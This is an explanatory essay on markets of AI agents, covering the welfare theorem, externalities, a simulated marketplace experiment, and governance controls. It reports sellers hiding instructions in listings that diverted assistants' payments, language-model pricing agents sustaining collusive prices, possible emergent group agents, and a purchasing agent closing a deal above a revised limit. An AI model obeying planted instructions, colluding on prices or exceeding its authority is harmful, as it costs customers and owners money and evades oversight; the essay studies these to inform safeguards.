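When designers divide powers among several agents, the agents can recombine those powers by exchanging free text. If one agent reads web pages, another reads private files and a third sends emails, a malicious instruction could pass from the first to the second, and private data from the second to the third. Designers therefore have to restrict the messages as well as the agents, which is one reason Hyland and colleagues want agents to communicate in fixed formats. They also warn against giving a coordinator access to everything, since this would recreate the single powerful agent that the design was meant to avoid.

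A market may have no designer to set these limits. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents could form a group agent, as people form corporations, with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. This could happen suddenly if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks, and perhaps even without a central coordinator. People might not notice at first. The researchers suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members could solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.

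That test measures what a network can do, but not whether it has a goal. Supply chains make computers that no single company could make, but this doesn't show that a supply chain has one. Tomašev and colleagues themselves distinguish firms, which act as units, from markets, where prices coordinate people who have separate aims. A market may not have a representative agent whose goal an observer could describe. It would therefore be useful to also check whether a network keeps working towards the same outcome when its members or their instructions change.

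The evidence that such group agents are forming is still weak. Reid and colleagues list "emergent collective agency" as a risk and cite Riedl's guessing game as evidence that language models organise themselves into goal-directed groups. But Riedl's measures don't involve goals, and his main result changed with the baseline. The possibility still deserves attention, partly because such a group might be very capable. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence.

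### The first welfare theorem

Economists have a precise argument that a market can serve its members without a controller. It is called the first welfare theorem, and it explains why the traders in peppers and mushrooms reached a Pareto-optimal division. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each published a general proof in 1951. Suppose that at the current prices, what traders want to buy matches what others want to sell. The theorem guarantees that the division is then Pareto-optimal, under four assumptions:

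- **Price-taking:** every trader treats the prices as fixed and chooses the best bundle of goods it can afford.
- **Complete markets:** everything the traders care about has a price, including future deliveries and insurance against each risk.
- **Wants that are never satiated:** whatever a trader has, some slightly different bundle would be better.
- **No effects on outsiders:** each trade affects only the people who take part in it.

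To prove this, suppose another division of the same goods would make Alice better off and nobody worse off. Alice's new bundle must cost more than her wealth, because otherwise she would have bought it. Each other trader's new bundle must cost at least as much as that trader's wealth, because otherwise the trader would have bought a slightly different bundle that was better still. So the new division costs more than the traders' total wealth. But their total wealth is the value of the goods they own, and the new division contains the same goods. This is a contradiction, so no such division exists.

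The theorem doesn't require the market to have a utility function, so it applies even to traders who don't form a single agent. But it can fail for agents whose wants are deliberately limited, and Hyland and colleagues include incentives to settle for a good enough result among their possible limits. Suppose one program owns ten hours of computing time, needs only six and has no use for money. Another program needs four hours but owns nothing. At any price above zero, the first program may keep all ten hours, and the second can't afford any. Neither can gain by trading, although the first could give away its four spare hours and help the second without hurting itself. An owner may accept this waste because a limit on wants would also have stopped the purchasing program that bankrupted its owner by buying ink.

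A division can also be Pareto-optimal but unfair, as when one trader owns everything and wants to keep it all. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore suggests giving every user the same amount of virtual currency to spend at auctions, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The aim is for nobody to prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets may not be enough, because a more capable agent can bid more cleverly. The paper cites an experiment in which more capable agents negotiated better deals for their users.

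### A trade that harms a third party

A market can be perfectly efficient for its traders and still harm other people. Suppose a shop's purchasing program and a haulier's delivery program agree on deliveries at three in the morning. Each owner gains $5 per delivery, but the lorry wakes a neighbour, who would pay $20 each time to avoid being woken. The deal is efficient for the two owners, because cancelling it would leave both worse off. But if the neighbour's loss counts too, each delivery does $10 more harm than good.

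If the neighbour also had a program in the negotiation, it could pay each owner $7 to cancel. Each owner would then be $2 better off than with the delivery, and the neighbour would be $6 better off, but he would be paying $14 for quiet that used to be free. If the law gave him a right to quiet, the owners would have to pay him at least $20 to allow a delivery that is worth only $10 to them. The lorry stays away in both cases, but the law determines whether the neighbour has to pay for that.

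Bargaining is much harder when the harm is spread out. If a deal costs a thousand residents two cents each, it isn't worth anyone's time to negotiate. Better trading programs could make the problem worse by finding more of these deals. If they find a hundred a night instead of ten, the owners' total gain rises from $100 to $1,000, and the residents' total loss rises from $200 to $2,000. *Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges a related gap in its auctions, which take account only of people whose agents take part.

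Traders can harm one another in the same way when they share something that has no price. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language models shared resources such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models usually used up the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Each fish one agent catches leaves fewer for the others, and this effect has no price. GovSim therefore violates both the assumption of complete markets and the idea that a choice affects only those who agree to it.

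### A simulated market for meals and repairs

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested how well language models trade when there are many possible partners. In *Magentic Marketplace*, they simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, running each experiment five times. The customers' language-model assistants looked for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, asked about prices and services, and paid, while other language-model agents answered for the businesses.

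An order was worth something only if it met all of a customer's requirements. The benefit to the customer was

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the items. For example, if a meal costs $20 on average, paying $18 for a suitable one gives a benefit of $22. Paying the same amount to a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for gives −$18.

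When the search tool supplied the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. All the models did worse when they had to write their own searches. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to restaurant customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

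The assistants also had a strong tendency to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%). Taking the first acceptable offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, but otherwise businesses gain more by answering quickly than by lowering their prices.

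An assistant that pays the first business to reply violates the price-taking assumption, because it isn't choosing the best option it can afford. Dishonest sellers violate the assumption of complete markets, because a customer can't reliably buy a meal from a restaurant with a real award if any restaurant can claim to have one. Some businesses in the experiment advertised invented awards or hid instructions to the assistants in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but hidden instructions often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two smaller models.

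The models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The simulated businesses also couldn't learn from earlier sales, but real businesses and the company running the search tool could. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents, so consumers lose even though nobody has agreed to harm them.

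### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Sellers who stop treating prices as fixed can also make a market inefficient. Suppose a product costs $6 to make, two sellers each charge $10, and a customer would pay up to $8. The customer buys nothing, although a sale at $7 would benefit both sides. The sellers can keep the price at $10 without communicating if each learns that the other matches every price cut, so cutting prices gains nothing.

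Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models as pricing agents in markets with two and three sellers. In both kinds of market, at least one model kept prices above the competitive level, at which no seller could gain by changing only its own price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) connects such experiments to earlier research in which simpler learning programs also reached high prices in repeated competition, so the problem doesn't depend on an ability to negotiate in words.

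Some evidence also comes from real markets, though not with language models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews research on German petrol stations. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Reid and colleagues estimate that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors.

High prices are harder to sustain if one seller is impatient. Suppose two sellers each earn $5 a week while both keep their prices high. Either could undercut the other and earn $10 for one week, but would earn nothing afterwards because the other would respond by selling at cost. If a seller values each week's income at 90% of the previous week's, cooperation is worth $5 / (1 − 0.9) = $50 to it, so it keeps its price high. At 40%, cooperation is worth about $8.33, so it undercuts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent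 Collusion* (2026) also concludes, from a model of repeated pricing, that differences in patience undermine collusion. But differences alone may not be enough. In this example, a seller at 90% and a seller at 80% would both cooperate, because cooperation is worth $25 even to the less patient one.

Two sellers that keep prices high can look like a single agent that owns both shops. A change in costs would help distinguish the two cases. If one shop's costs rose, a single owner would move sales to the shop with lower costs. Separate sellers wouldn't normally do this unless they shared profits, because the one with higher costs would lose its income. Coordinated prices can therefore harm customers even when no group agent exists.

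### Who can apply controls

Reid and colleagues divide systems of AI agents into three tiers according to who governs them. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do when they join an online marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no authority covers them all. Owners have less control at each successive tier.

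The table gives some of the controls that Reid and colleagues propose for the second tier.

| Problem | The agent's owner | The agreement between owners | The platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest bargaining | Have a person approve large deals | Set standards of conduct and cancellation periods | Keep reputation records and verify claims |
| Price collusion | Monitor agents' messages and reasoning | Make monitoring compulsory and require owners to share the results | Look for synchronised prices and suspend trading |
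| Overuse of a shared resource | None listed | Set usage limits | Charge for use or ration it |

An owner can do little alone to protect a shared resource, because agents that hold back lose out to agents that don't. An owner may not want to stop price collusion, since it gains from the high prices and its customers pay them. Reid and colleagues therefore want the agreement to make monitoring compulsory. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also be reluctant to enforce this. Lee and Park found that monitoring an agent's written reasoning isn't enough by itself, so the platform also has to watch the prices. Competition law may not help, because it generally treats collusion as illegal only if the firms made an agreement, and programs that only react to each other's prices may never make one.

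Speed causes problems even when everyone is honest. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal alone because the seller has already accepted. The company could prevent the mistake by making the agent check its limit again before committing. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel, but only the platform or the agreement can impose one on the seller.

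Some of these controls make the welfare theorem's assumptions more realistic. Action against collusion makes sellers behave more like price-takers, verified claims let customers buy what they actually want, and charges for shared resources put a price on effects that had none. If all the assumptions held, the theorem would guarantee efficiency among the traders. Spending limits and cancellation periods are useful whether or not the assumptions hold, but they work only if someone enforces them.

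The neighbour who wakes at three in the morning isn't a party to any agreement between the shop and the haulier. Their platform could work perfectly without protecting him, so a court, a regulator or a tax has to do so. A tax of $20 per delivery would make the deal unprofitable without anyone having to inspect the programs' goals. But the authorities would have to know about each delivery and who was responsible for it.

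Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation either restrict what its agents can do on the open internet or have them deal only with agents that meet shared standards. The second option depends on services that mostly don't exist yet. No widely trusted body issues identities to AI agents, and no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.
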